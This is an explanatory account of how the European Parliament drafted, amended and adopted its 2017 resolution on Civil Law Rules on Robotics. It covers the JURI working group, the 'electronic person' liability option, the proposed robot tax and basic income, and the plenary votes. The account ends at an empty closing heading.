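# How the European Parliament drafted and adopted its 2017 resolution on Civil Law Rules on Robotics

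## How Parliament can ask for a law, and the working group that began the file

In *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution of 16 February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), to propose a directive on robots and artificial intelligence. A directive is an EU law that each member state must carry over into its own law. The members of the Parliament wanted common rules on who pays when a robot causes damage, and also made requests about ethics, testing, jobs, a register of advanced robots and a possible European agency. EU Reporter's *#Robots and #ArtificialIntelligence* (2017), an account from the day of the vote, mentions accidents with driverless cars as an example and the members' worry that the EU would otherwise have to follow other countries' standards.

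Most people who have heard of the resolution know it for one of the possible ways it listed to settle liability. The members asked the Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots, in the long run, the status of "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they cause. Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs (JURI) mentioned the idea in its press release of 12 January 2017, *Robots* (European Parliament, 2017), and newspapers reported it the same day. European Sources Online's *Initiative on civil law rules on robotics and artificial intelligence* lists a Guardian article headlined "Give robots 'personhood' status, EU committee argues" and a BBC report on robots' legal status and kill switches. Because of the way the EU makes its laws, neither JURI nor Parliament as a whole had the power to give robots any status.

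### Who may propose a law

In most national parliaments a member can introduce a bill. In the EU, Article 17 of the Treaty on European Union reserves that step for the Commission. Parliament and the Council, where the governments of the member states sit, can amend, adopt or reject a proposed law, but with a few narrow exceptions they cannot introduce one. A quarter of the member states can propose a law on police cooperation, for instance, and Parliament drafts the rules for its own elections, but none of the exceptions covers compensation for damage by robots.

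Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) allows Parliament, by a majority of its component members, to request a proposal from the Commission on any matter where Parliament thinks that carrying out the Treaties requires an EU law. If the Commission declines, it must give its reasons. Parliament calls a file of this kind a legislative-initiative request and gives it the code INL. The Council has a similar power under Article 241, but needs only a simple majority to use it.

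In the 2014 to 2019 parliamentary term, Rules 46 and 52 of Parliament's Rules of Procedure governed how a committee could ask for a law. A committee that wanted to write a report on its own initiative first needed authorisation from the Conference of Presidents, which consists of Parliament's President and the leaders of the political groups. The committee then chose a rapporteur, the member who drafts the text and steers it to the vote, and the other groups could name "shadow rapporteurs" to follow the file. Under Rule 46, the text had to name the Treaty article on which the future law would rest and recommend what the law should contain. The European Parliament's *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016), written by the rapporteur, Mady Delvaux of Luxembourg, therefore has an annex on what the Commission's proposal should contain. The legal basis was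 Article 114 TFEU, which allows the EU to align national laws for its internal market. JURI defended that choice in its committee report, the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), arguing that member states were already writing different laws and that these differences would hinder a technology that crosses borders.

Other committees could send opinions to the committee responsible. Six did so on robotics: transport, civil liberties, employment, environment, industry and the internal market. The transport and civil liberties committees had a stronger position because they were "associated" committees under Rule 54. The committee responsible had to accept an associated committee's amendments without a vote where they concerned matters within that committee's exclusive competence. JURI then voted by simple majority on the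 amendments and the whole text, and sent the result to the plenary, the full Parliament.

The plenary vote is the hard step because a request under Article 225 needs a majority of Parliament's component members. That means more than half of all members, present or not, which came to 376 in a Parliament of 751. An absence or an abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote against. If 600 members vote and nobody abstains, an ordinary resolution passes with 301 votes, but an Article 225 request still needs 376, or about 63 per cent of those voting. This threshold applied only to the final vote on the whole text. Amendments, and single paragraphs on which a group had asked for a separate vote, needed only a majority of the votes cast, so a disputed passage could stay in with far fewer votes than the resolution itself needed.

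An ordinary own-initiative report (INI) is a weaker instrument. It sets out Parliament's view and may urge the Commission to act. It passes by a majority of the votes cast, needs no legal basis for a future law, and does not trigger the duty to give reasons under Article 225. Most INIs also went through the plenary with only a short presentation, but Rule 52 excluded requests for legislation from this shortcut. JURI was handling several INIs when the robotics file began. The Council of the European Union's *Summary record of the meeting of the European Parliament Committee* (2015) shows that the Green member Felix Reda presented one at JURI's February 2015 meeting, on how the EU's 2001 copyright directive was working, with ideas for reform.

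The two types of report are easy to confuse because Rule 46 built on the own-initiative procedure of Rule 52. Even the rapporteur called hers an "own-initiative report" when the legal scholar Yueh-Hsuan Weng interviewed her for the website Robohub (Weng (2016), in *A European perspective on robot law*). The file number, 2015/2103(INL), shows that it was a legislative-initiative report.

### The working group of 2015

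JURI came to robots through a research project. In 2012 a consortium of experts in law, engineering and philosophy began RoboLaw, a study of how the law should deal with new robotic technology. According to The Economist's *Robot jurisprudence* (2014), the project cost €1.9 million, of which the Commission paid €1.4 million. Legal scholars had written about intelligent machines since the 1980s, but the researchers argued in their *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the Commission's research database, that much of that work was sketchy and offered no concrete rules. They published their own guidelines on 22 September 2014.

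Two days later they had an audience in Parliament, at a JURI workshop on where EU law might go next. *Upcoming Issues of EU Law* (2014), the European Parliament's volume of the workshop papers, lists the five topics the committee had chosen: robotics, the application of EU law, its implementation, private international law and intellectual property. Andrea Bertolini and Erica Palmerini presented the paper on robots, according to *EP Paper on future of European Private International Law* (2014) by Kramer, who also spoke there.

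On 20 January 2015, less than four months after the workshop, JURI decided to set up a working group on the legal questions that robots and artificial intelligence raise. *Dr. Bertolini will present his research on the Regulation of Robotics* (2016), published by Bertolini's own Europe Regulates Robotics Summer School, says that his appearance set off an intense debate in the EU institutions and led to the group's creation. The school had an obvious interest in saying so, but Delvaux, who was JURI's vice-chair, gave Weng an account that fits. She said that she had learned of RoboLaw at a workshop in the autumn of 2014 and that its results "laid the cornerstone" of Parliament's work.

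The EU was also funding robots that, in Delvaux's view, its laws barely covered. EU Reporter noted in 2016 that the Commission had set aside €700 million up to 2020 for SPARC, its programme for European robotics. In an interview that EuropaWire (2015) reprinted on 23 April 2015, Delvaux pointed out that the EU's machinery directive covered the speed and some technical parameters of industrial robots but not their intelligence. She also argued that the United States, China, Korea and Japan had ambitious projects, and that without its own legal framework, Europe would see its market "invaded by robots from outside".

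JURI wrote in its committee report that the group "primarily aimed at drafting civil law rules". On the group's web page, *Working Group on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence*, it described a more modest task, which was to reflect on the legal issues, give members information and contact with academic experts, and "pave the way" for such rules. The second description is closer to what a working group can do, because only a committee can table a report. The group's conclusions had to go through a rapporteur's draft and a vote in JURI, and any bill would still have to come from the Commission.

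The working group included members of JURI and of the committees on industry, research and energy; internal market and consumer protection; and employment and social affairs. All the political groups had a seat, according to EuropaWire, and the working group was planned to run for at least a year. Its chair was Delvaux, a member of the Socialists and Democrats (S&D). She had studied classical literature and worked as a teacher until 1989, then held several ministerial posts in Luxembourg, including transport and telecommunications, before entering the European Parliament in 2014.

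The group's web page lists meetings on 3 March, 16 June and 27 September 2016, and describes the September meeting as the last. The group probably also met earlier, since the consultancy Political Intelligence reported a launch, and Delvaux was describing the group's work to the press in April 2015. The June and September meetings came after Delvaux's draft report of 31 May 2016, so the group kept meeting while other members prepared their amendments.

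The experts the group heard are harder to identify. JURI wrote only that they came "from very diverse backgrounds" and that the resolution included their contributions. The known speakers appeared at events of the full committee. One was Bertolini, who returned for a public hearing in April 2016 to speak on liability models and ways of managing the risks of robotic products. FinChannel dates that hearing to 21 April and quotes JURI's chair, the Czech member Pavel Svoboda, on the need to consider the moral side of new technology. A workshop with national parliaments followed on 17 October. Its draft programme, the European Parliament's *Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* (2016), lists the computer scientist Francesca Rossi of IBM Research and the University of Padova among the speakers on ethics.

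### Why civil liability came first

Civil liability is the part of private law that decides when one person owes another compensation for harm. JURI gave its reason for beginning there in a single recital, one of the "whereas" clauses that open a resolution. It wrote only that starting with civil liability was appropriate "in view of the stage reached in the development of robotics and AI". The argument for this choice is in the neighbouring recitals of the committee report.

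Under the ordinary rules, liability falls on a human being, such as the manufacturer, owner or user, who could have foreseen the harm and avoided it. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive of 1985, the victim does not have to prove that the producer was careless, but must still prove the damage, a defect in the product and the causal link between them. If a robot learns from its own experience and does something harmful that its makers could not have predicted, there may be no careless person and no provable defect. JURI argued that the traditional rules would not determine who has to pay in such a case.

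The size of this gap is open to dispute, even on JURI's own account. The committee also acknowledged that the existing rules on product liability and harmful actions did apply to damage by robots, and that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could face strict liability (liability without fault). The difficulty therefore lay in borderline cases, which JURI expected to become more common as machines became more autonomous. The French jurist Nathalie Nevejans judged the priority in a similar way in *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (2016), a study she wrote for the committee. She argued that many branches of law, such as copyright, could cope with robots through a few adjustments, but that whole chapters of civil liability law might need rethinking if nobody could easily trace the damage to human error. She finished the study in October 2016, so it supports the committee's choice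 but cannot have prompted it.

There were also more practical reasons. Parliament's rules made JURI responsible for civil and commercial law and for ethical questions about new technologies. The employment committee was responsible for jobs, which the consultancy Political Intelligence called the "first-order question" about robots. The consultancy also doubted that regulation could do much about employment. Delvaux wanted to deal first with machines that were already in use or about to arrive. In April 2015 she said androids were "our last concern". In July 2016 she told Weng that self-driving cars and drones should come first and that an "e-personality" for robots could be an option later.

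She also told Weng that the word "civil" was in the title because the report excluded the military use of robots. A lawyer might instead take it to refer to private law. Both meanings fit the text, which leaves out weapons and centres on private law.

### The study for the STOA panel

Parliament's Science and Technology Options Assessment panel (STOA), a body of members who commission research on new technologies, also did preparatory work. Its study *Ethical Aspects of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) covered networks of computers, robots and artificial intelligence that act on the physical world, and looked ahead as far as 2050. In the first of three phases, experts surveyed technical trends in seven fields, including health care, farming, manufacturing and transport. The project team then wrote scenarios to identify "soft impacts", which are effects on people's lives and values that are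 hard to measure. Finally, lawyers used the scenarios to identify EU laws that might need revision. This gave members a list of legislation to check that went well beyond liability.

Some of the study's influence is visible in the documents. A draft opinion from one of the committees consulted, reproduced on the website Parltrack, cites the study for the claim that digital technology could add €1.25 trillion in value to European manufacturing in 2025. Delvaux's draft had a recital on the "soft impacts" of robots on human dignity where they replace human care and companionship, and the phrase probably came from the study. The committee report dropped the phrase and did not include the study in its list of references. The reference appears only in the resolution, so members must have added it at the plenary stage. Delvaux singled out the STOA team for thanks in the plenary debate of 15 February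 2017 (European Parliament, 2017).

### The rapporteur and her shadows

Delvaux had become rapporteur by 23 April 2015, when EuropaWire named her as the author of the coming report. She both chaired the working group and wrote the report that was to present its findings, which may be why later accounts don't clearly separate the group's work from hers. Nevejans, for instance, wrote that the group delivered the draft report, although formally it was Delvaux's.

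Five political groups appointed shadow rapporteurs. Parltrack lists Therese Comodini Cachia for the centre-right European People's Party, Angel Dzhambazki for the European Conservatives and Reformists, Jean-Marie Cavada for the liberals (ALDE), Max Andersson for the Greens and Laura Ferrara for Europe of Freedom and Direct Democracy, a Eurosceptic group. It lists no JURI shadow rapporteur for the left-wing GUE/NGL or the far-right Europe of Nations and Freedom, although Georg Mayer of that far-right group wrote the transport committee's opinion.

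## The draft report of May 2016 and its revision in committee

Delvaux's 22-page draft of 31 May 2016 had two main parts. The first was a motion for a resolution, in which Parliament would give its views and ask the Commission to look into various ideas. The second was the annex on the directive. Electronic persons appear only in the motion.

### What Delvaux asked for

In the European Parliament's draft report, Delvaux first set out which machines the law should cover. A "smart" robot would gain autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data with its environment, and would adapt its behaviour to that environment. The ability to learn was optional, but the robot had to have some physical form, which excluded software that runs only on a computer. Delvaux still described robots as physical machines in EU Reporter's *Rise of the #robots*, an interview from the day of the committee vote. In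 her study for JURI, Nevejans called a common definition essential but pointed out that some of the machines in the draft did not fit the one it proposed, since surgeons operate most surgical robots remotely and most drones also have a human operator.

The draft report proposed an EU-wide register of advanced robots. A new European agency would run it, advise public authorities and report to Parliament every year. Delvaux asked for "a proper budget" for the agency, but wrote in paragraph 37 that her proposal would have no financial implications. JURI later corrected that statement.

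Delvaux wanted strict liability to be the general rule. A victim would have to prove only the damage and that the robot's behaviour had caused it, not that the robot was defective. Insurance would be compulsory, possibly at the producer's expense, and a fund would pay where no insurance covered the damage.

The annex also contained a charter on robotics, which the Commission was to take into account when it proposed laws. The charter included a voluntary code of conduct for engineers, a code for research ethics committees, and two "licences", one for designers and one for users, which were lists of duties and permissions. For example, designers should build in kill switches and make sure that people could recognise a robot as a robot, and users were not allowed to turn a robot into a weapon.

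Finally, companies would have to disclose how many smart robots they used, how much they saved in social security contributions by using robots instead of people, and what share of their revenue came from robotics and artificial intelligence. Delvaux worried that social security would run short of money if robots took over much human work and the tax system stayed the same. She suggested that governments might need the companies' figures for taxation and social security contributions, but she did not propose a tax on robots. She also invited all member states to seriously consider a general basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work.

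### How an electronic person would pay

Paragraph 31 of the draft report listed six options for the Commission to explore when it assessed the impact of its future law. The last was electronic person status. The other five concerned insurance and the fund, and they help to explain what the status was for.

Under one option, the manufacturer, programmer, owner or user could limit their liability by giving the robot a compensation fund. Suppose a delivery robot with a €10,000 fund wrecks equipment worth €15,000 and injures a passer-by. The equipment's owner could recover at most €10,000, but the passer-by could claim for the whole injury because the limit applied only to property damage. A registration number would let anyone who dealt with the robot look up its fund, the limit and the contributors.

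Delvaux also wanted the fund to be able to receive investments, donations and payments for the robot's services, as well as compensate victims. The robot would then have something like its own money. If it also became an electronic person, it would owe the compensation itself and could pay from the fund, much as a limited company pays its debts from its own assets rather than its shareholders'. Delvaux did not spell out this last step, but it is the most natural reading of the list, since victims could not collect compensation from a robot that had no assets.

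The annex recommended compulsory insurance and a fund but did not mention electronic persons. Even the original draft therefore called on the Commission to legislate for insurance but only to study personhood.

### Nevejans's objections

Nevejans approved of several of Delvaux's ideas, including the charter, and found the strict liability rule "very interesting", but called legal personality for robots "as unhelpful as it is inappropriate".

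Nevejans first considered why the law might recognise a person. Campaigners want legal personality for animals because animals can suffer, but Delvaux had not claimed that robots were conscious, so the status could only be a practical device for making them liable. Companies are a better precedent, since the law already treats them as persons. But Nevejans argued that a company can act in law only because human beings act for it. If a human also acted for the electronic person, the new status would be an elaborate fiction that served no purpose. Otherwise, the law would have to treat a machine without consciousness or a will of its own as a legal actor. Nevejans thought this was impossible at the time and probably would be for a long while, and she doubted that anyone could foresee it within the 10 to 15 years that Delvaux wanted the law to cover.

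She then asked which rights an electronic person would have. A robot with a right not to be destroyed might refuse to cross a dangerous area, and a care robot might demand a salary before looking after an elderly patient, so nobody would buy such machines. She also feared that the status would blur the line between humans and machines, and she traced its appeal to science fiction. If the aim was to compensate victims, she argued, insurance would work far better, perhaps with a fund.

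Companies are legal persons with no right to retire or take leave, and a legislator could limit a robot's rights just as narrowly. A company's legal status also serves a purpose even though people run it, because it separates the debts of the business from the money of its owners. The insurance argument is harder to answer. Under Delvaux's own options, a fund could already limit the owner's liability and compensate the victim without making the robot a legal person, so it is unclear what the status would add.

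Delvaux does not appear to have replied to the study in public, but in October 2016, the month Nevejans finished it, she proposed deleting her own statement that it was increasingly urgent to decide whether robots should have a legal status. Nevejans may not have influenced this proposal, since Delvaux had already put off the idea of legal status in her July interview with Weng.

### The amendments in JURI

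Parltrack lists 926 amendments to the file across all committees. Those from JURI's members fill two documents, PE592.395 and PE592.405. The first, the European Parliament's *Amendment 1* (2016), is dated 26 October and contains amendments 1 to 132. Amendment 105 still concerns recital S, so the second document probably contains most of the changes to the numbered paragraphs and the annex. JURI's members therefore tabled more than 132 amendments, and probably many more.

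The shadow rapporteur of the European People's Party (EPP) was among the members who proposed the most amendments. Parltrack's *Activities of Therese COMODINI CACHIA related to 2015/2103(INL)* lists 31 from her, and its *Activities of Mady DELVAUX related to 2015/2103(INL)* lists 19 from Delvaux.

Much of the argument over personhood was about recital S. Delvaux had written there that autonomous robots made the ordinary liability rules insufficient, and that new rules should focus on how a machine could be "partly or entirely" responsible for what it did. She had then raised the question of legal status. Gilles Lebreton, a French far-right member, proposed deleting the recital (amendment 99). In amendment 100, Delvaux removed the sentence on legal status but kept the wording on a machine's responsibility. In amendment 101, Comodini Cachia and her EPP colleague Tadeusz Zwiefka replaced Delvaux's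 claim with the questions of whether the ordinary rules were sufficient and who should be liable when nobody could trace the harm to a particular human. JURI adopted their version with small changes.

In amendment 14, Comodini Cachia, Zwiefka and Michał Boni also asked Parliament to note that researchers and innovators thought it might be too early for a liability framework, and that one could hinder innovation. JURI did not include this in its report.

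### The six opinions

Delvaux's draft mentioned only four opinion committees. She added the transport and civil liberties committees in her own amendment. All six voted in October and November 2016, and the committee report contains their opinions and the vote results.

| Committee | Rapporteur | Vote held | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal market | Dita Charanzová | 11 October | 35 | 1 | 1 |
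| Environment and public health | Cristian-Silviu Buşoi | 13 October | 61 | 0 | 0 |
| Industry | Kaja Kallas | 13 October | 54 | 1 | 3 |
| Employment | Ádám Kósa | 8 November | 36 | 7 | 9 |
| Transport (associated) | Georg Mayer | 10 November | 22 | 5 | 0 |
| Civil liberties (associated) | Michał Boni | 17 November | 47 | 0 | 2 |

The internal market committee wanted robots to need testing and approval in only one member state, and doubted that self-driving cars required new insurance rules. The industry committee asked for better networks and open standards, and warned that new intellectual property rights could hold back innovation. It also wanted robots to complement human abilities, not replace them. JURI included the sentences on testing and on complementing human abilities in its report.

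The environment committee concentrated on health care. It said that a human surgeon should always plan the treatment and take the final decision, a principle JURI also adopted. The members did not want doctors to face more liability as a result of having to use robots, and suggested placing more of it on hospitals and manufacturers.

The employment committee was the most divided, with 16 of its 52 voters against or abstaining. It asked the Commission to study job losses and to assess how far working hours could fall without loss of income. It also kept a version of Delvaux's proposal that companies report their robots, and the robots' share of turnover, for tax purposes. One committee amendment, reproduced by Parltrack, had gone further, suggesting a tax on robots and an unconditional basic salary. The committee kept the amendment's phrase about "new financing options" for social protection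 but dropped both examples.

On liability, the transport committee distinguished between automated vehicles, where the driver must keep watching the road and remains responsible, and autonomous vehicles, where nobody has to watch. The existing rules could stay for automated vehicles but needed to change for autonomous ones. JURI did not adopt this distinction, though it took over several other passages on transport. The civil liberties committee was mainly concerned with privacy and human control. It also repeated Parliament's demand for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but JURI left that demand out of its report, which dealt with civil uses. None of the six opinions called for electronic persons.

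### How JURI changed the electronic person

The option became paragraph 59(f) in the committee report. JURI kept the central idea that "at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots" could become electronic persons, but made four changes to the surrounding text.

| Draft report, paragraph 31(f) | Committee report, paragraph 59(f) |
|---|---|
| "a specific legal status for robots" | "a specific legal status for robots in the long run" |
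| electronic persons "with specific rights and obligations, including that of making good any damage" | electronic persons "responsible for making good any damage" |
| "applying electronic personality" | "possibly applying electronic personality" |
| "smart autonomous decisions" | "autonomous decisions" |

The second change is the most important. Delvaux's electronic person would have had rights, as well as duties beyond compensating for damage. JURI's version keeps only the duty to compensate and states no rights. This removes the basis for Nevejans's examples of robots that demand leave or a salary, but it also makes the option harder to understand, because someone who must pay for damage needs to be able to own something.

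JURI also cut the passage on investments, donations and payments to robots. Careless editing left a sentence in paragraph 59(b) incomplete. The fund would still "not only" guarantee compensation, but the half of the sentence giving its other purpose is missing.

Paragraph 56 changed direction more clearly. The draft had made other parties less responsible the more autonomous a robot was, whereas the committee report made a robot's trainer more responsible the more autonomous it was and the longer it had been trained. JURI added that "at least at the present stage the responsibility must lie with a human". This rules out the electronic person as an answer to accidents in the near future, but is consistent with paragraph 59(f), which is about the long run. Even Delvaux's original code for engineers had treated "humans, not robots, as the responsible agents".

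JURI weakened several of the draft's demands. Delvaux had called for an agency, but the committee only asked the Commission to consider one. It wanted a register only for the categories of robot that needed it. Instead of making strict liability the rule, it asked the Commission to evaluate first whether to use strict liability or a "risk management approach", which focuses on the person able to reduce the risk and deal with the consequences, whether or not that person was careless. The annex still recommended compulsory insurance and a fund, but no longer included a duty on companies to report their use of robots.

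Many readers did not learn of these changes in January. According to European Parliament records, JURI tabled its report only on 27 January 2017, fifteen days after the vote. Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, said the adopted text was not yet public and quoted the draft instead. Other outlets were less careful. In The Irish Times' *EU report calls for European robotics agency*, the electronic persons still had "specific rights and obligations". The Independent's *EU to vote on declaring robots to be ‘electronic persons‘* said new laws should focus on how machines could be held responsible, an idea from Delvaux's version of recital S that JURI had replaced.

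### The vote of 12 January 2017

JURI adopted the amended text by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The committee report lists 22 members as present, one more than the number of votes, but does not show how each of them voted, so the two opponents and their reasons remain unknown. Lebreton, who was present and had tried to delete recital S, is a plausible opponent, though objecting to one recital does not prove that he voted against the whole report.

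Some outside critics thought the committee had made the text worse. The French bioethics news site Genethique argued in *European Parliament* that the report's answers were wrong on both technical and legal grounds, and that it shifted responsibility from people to robots. Paragraph 59(f) gives this complaint some support, since an electronic person would be "responsible" for damage, but paragraph 56 supports the opposite view.

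The report that JURI sent to the plenary also contained two passages on the economic effects of robots. Recital K suggested examining a tax on the work of robots, or a fee for using and maintaining them, to support and retrain people who had lost work. The recital came almost word for word from amendment 25 in the European Parliament's first file of amendments, by Eleftherios Synadinos, a Greek member elected for the far-right party Golden Dawn. Comodini Cachia had wanted to remove even Delvaux's milder remark about the current basis of taxation. JURI placed Synadinos's recital directly after one by the liberals Marietje Schaake, Matthijs van Miltenburg and Kaja Kallas, who argued that robots might not automatically replace jobs and that employment grew faster in occupations that used computers more.

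The passage on basic income, in paragraph 44, did begin with Delvaux, but JURI softened it. She had wanted member states to consider such an income seriously. The committee instead asked for "an inclusive debate" on new forms of employment and on the future of the tax and social systems, with a general basic income as one possibility. This was closer to amendment 38, in which Schaake and van Miltenburg had suggested a European debate on whether a universal basic income was desirable. Both passages stayed in the report until members removed them in plenary in February.

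## The plenary debate and votes of February 2017

Parliament debated the committee report in Strasbourg on Wednesday 15 February 2017 and voted on it the next day. Much of the argument was about the passages on the electronic person, the robot tax and the basic income.

### The debate

Delvaux opened by assuring Parliament that robots were not human beings, that nobody was proposing to treat them as such, and that she wanted to support Europe's robotics industry. According to the verbatim record, the European Parliament's *A robotikára vonatkozó polgári jogi szabályok* (2017), she then presented strict liability and risk management as two options without choosing between them. Her main concern was that someone compensated for the damage. Her own draft had made strict liability the rule, so she was now defending JURI's more cautious version. She also suggested zones where companies could test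 robots in real conditions, and said that data protection would be the greatest challenge because robots collect large amounts of information and it is unclear who owns it.

She spent more time on work, saying that studies disagreed and nobody could predict whether robots would destroy more jobs than they created. But many people she met were worried, she said, and if work did become scarce, everyone would still need enough income for a decent life. She asked for a debate, backed by research, on a universal income and how to pay for it, and urged members not to shut that debate down before it had begun.

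Her own group, the S&D, largely supported her. Virginie Rozière quoted Elon Musk, who had said two days earlier that some kind of universal income would become necessary. Evelyn Regner wanted a fair distribution of the gains from robots and was open to a robot tax or a basic income. Guillaume Balas pointed out that the text did not call for a basic income, only for people to think about one.

Therese Comodini Cachia recommended a vote in favour on behalf of the EPP. She said the report was "prescriptive only on one element", that robots are not human. Several of her colleagues had reservations. JURI's chair, Pavel Svoboda, supported the report as a whole but planned to back amendments on legal status and basic income. Michał Boni said it was not the time for strong regulation or new taxes, and preferred programmes to help workers through the transition. Jiří Pospíšil thought a basic income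 had nothing to do with civil law.

The liberals sounded divided. Jasenko Selimovic, speaking for ALDE, supported the report although he found it "sometimes fearful". Kaja Kallas warned that a robot tax would "simply kill innovation" and drive engineers abroad, and Dita Charanzová opposed the proposed agency. Angel Dzhambazki, of the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), considered legislation premature and feared that consumers would end up paying for the insurance scheme and the agency. He was still considering whether to advise his group to vote against the report.

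On the left, Jiří Maštálka of GUE/NGL said that up to 140,000 people in the Czech Republic alone could lose their jobs by 2025. His colleague João Pimenta Lopes objected to the agency, to EU harmonisation and to the report's failure to condemn military robots. Jan Philipp Albrecht, for the Greens, found the Commission too hesitant and wanted rules on liability and safety without delay. Dario Tamburrano, an Italian member of the Eurosceptic group Europe of Freedom and Direct Democracy (EFDD), called the report the most lucid and far-sighted text he had read in Parliament and hoped that the next day's vote would not wreck it.

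### The objections to electronic persons

Members of several political groups that rarely agree opposed the electronic person. Gilles Lebreton, of the far-right Europe of Nations and Freedom (ENF), argued that the status would free manufacturers and users from all responsibility, which would please powerful lobbies. Marijana Petir, a Croatian EPP member who had tabled amendments against the idea, made the same argument about manufacturers and owners. Kallas worried that consumers could not become active users of robots if the law put all the responsibility on robots or manufacturers.

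Other members objected to the legal category itself. Pospíšil said that European law had recognised only natural and legal persons since the Romans, and that Parliament should not add another kind without a much longer debate. José Bové, a French Green, argued that the law of persons covered only human beings and groups of them. Lebreton and Petir also objected on moral grounds. Lebreton cited the Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain on the spiritual side of the human person, and Petir said that robots were lifeless objects.

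The argument about responsibility is the most serious of these, and the limited liability in option (c) of paragraph 59 gave it some support. If the robot itself owed the damages, a victim whose property loss exceeded the limit might have nobody else to sue. But the limit would cause most of this harm, whether or not robots were electronic persons.

Arne Gericke, a German ECR member, compared the report to a penny dreadful and called legal personality for robots a bioethical "no-go". He said that paragraph 56 required the creation of a special legal status. That status appeared in paragraph 59(f), as one of several options to study, while paragraph 56 placed responsibility on a human. Regner reminded him that companies have legal personality too, and asked whether he had read the report. He replied that he only wanted to close gaps, so that no car could become a legal person while its manufacturer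 escaped liability.

At the end of the debate, Delvaux returned to what she called the vexed question of legal personality for robots. She insisted that the report asked the Commission to examine the implications of all the legal solutions under discussion, and did not say that robots should receive legal personality. She was astonished that a parliament would refuse to debate ideas that people were already publishing in books. She only wanted everyone to look at the matter calmly, argue, listen and decide afterwards. Her description of the text was accurate, but it did not fully answer her critics, because Parliament could choose which options to recommend for study.

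### The thirteen amendments

The European Parliament's official minutes, *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017), list 28 roll-call votes on the file. Many concerned a single sentence or word, because the political groups had asked for separate and split votes. ALDE made most of these requests.

There were only 13 plenary amendments. ALDE tabled the first and the S&D the next two. Amendments 4 to 8 came from individual members, who needed at least 38 signatures, and amendments 9 to 13 came from the EFDD. Members rejected amendments 5 to 13.

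| Amendment | Authors | Passage | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | EFDD | Paragraph 1, definition of robots | 102 | 495 | 29 |
| 5 and 10 (identical) | Over 38 members; EFDD | Heading "Human repair and enhancement" | 125 | 485 | 24 |
| 6 and 11 (identical) | Over 38 members; EFDD | Paragraph 36, repair and enhancement | 119 | 476 | 33 |
| 7 and 12 (identical) | Over 38 members; EFDD | Paragraph 44, social security and basic income | 112 | 504 | 10 |
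| 8 and 13 (identical) | Over 38 members; EFDD | Deletion of paragraph 59(f), electronic persons | 285 | 313 | 20 |

Amendment 4 lapsed without a vote. Four EPP members, Albert Deß, Peter Liese, Teresa Jiménez-Becerril Barrio and Luis de Grandes Pascual, withdrew their signatures from amendments 4 to 8. Three ECR members added theirs, but amendment 4 was still left with fewer than 38 signatures. The minutes do not explain why amendments 5 to 8 did not also lapse, but they may have had more signatures to begin with. The numbering suggests that amendment 4 matched the EFDD's amendment 9. If it did, the lapse made little difference, because amendment 9 failed by almost 400 votes.

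The minutes list the passages but not the new wording, and they mark only amendments 8 and 13 as deletions. In his speech, Bové accepted robots that repair the human body but wanted to remove the idea of "enhancement", which he associated with transhumanism, a movement that hopes to improve human beings through technology. The amendments to paragraph 36 and its heading, which concern the human body, probably had the same aim.

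### The vote on the paragraphs

Members voted on the numbered paragraphs first. They kept the request to investigate whether a European agency should run the register of robots (412 votes to 202, with 14 abstentions), the warning that replacing human carers with robots could dehumanise care (501 to 120, with 10 abstentions) and the call for robot ethics committees in hospitals (456 to 143, with 30 abstentions).

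Parliament passed ALDE's amendment to paragraph 20. JURI had asked for a review of the rules on cameras and sensors in robots. Parliament instead asked only for the rules to be clarified when the EU implemented its General Data Protection Regulation.

The EPP and ALDE had requested a split vote on paragraph 44. Its opening, which asked the Commission to study how robots might affect social security systems, passed by 582 votes to 34, with 4 abstentions. Members rejected the rest, which called for an inclusive debate, by 328 votes to 286, with 8 abstentions. This removed the text on a basic income as well as the wider discussion of employment and taxes.

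Members then voted on the words "at least at the present stage" in paragraph 56, on which ALDE had requested a separate vote. Without them, the paragraph would have permanently ruled out holding robots responsible and contradicted the option of electronic personhood. Members kept the phrase, but the minutes do not record the vote count.

Members then voted on whether to delete paragraph 59(f), which contained the option of electronic personhood. They rejected the deletion by 313 votes to 285, with 20 abstentions, so the option stayed in the text. It would have been removed if 15 of the members who voted to keep it had switched sides. The resolution as a whole needed 376 votes to pass, 63 more than were cast to keep this paragraph.

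Parltrack's partial breakdown of this vote by country and group shows that both left and right were divided. In the EPP, German members voted 16 to 12 to delete the option and all seven Czechs voted the same way, but Polish members opposed deletion by 20 to 1 and French members by 13 to 1. Most of the S&D delegations listed voted to keep the option, but 17 of 21 Italian Socialists voted to delete it, as did 12 German Greens, 6 French Greens and 16 French members of the far right. The EFDD's 13 Italian members voted against their own group's amendment.

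Option (g), which attracted less attention, would have asked the Commission to consider a way for consumers to claim compensation collectively from the makers of defective intelligent machines. The EPP and ALDE requested a separate vote on it, and members rejected it without a recorded count. None of the other options on the list dealt with how victims could bring their claims.

### The annex and the recitals

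The annex passed without amendment. At ALDE's request, members voted separately on the four principles in the code for robotics researchers. The principle that robots should act in the best interests of humans passed by 606 votes to 12, with 2 abstentions. Fifty-eight members voted against the principle that robots should not harm a human, and the minutes do not record why.

Members voted on the recitals last and rejected recital K, which included the robot tax, by 302 votes to 288, with 22 abstentions. Eleftherios Synadinos had defended the tax in the debate, but Kallas and Boni had spoken against it, and both of their groups had asked for a separate vote. Members removed the whole recital, including its warning that robots might take over much human work without enough new jobs to replace it. They kept the next recital, on the possibility that robotics might concentrate wealth and influence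 in a few hands, by 309 votes to 301, with 9 abstentions. It became recital K of the resolution and does not mention a tax.

Recital AC raised the question of whether the law needed a new category for robots. ALDE requested a separate vote on that part, which passed by 433 votes to 170, with 7 abstentions. Many members were evidently willing to raise the question but did not want Parliament to name electronic persons as a possible answer.

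The two S&D amendments also passed. One added the STOA study to the list of references, and the other added a recital crediting Parliament's researchers with help on the charter.

### Two results for one resolution

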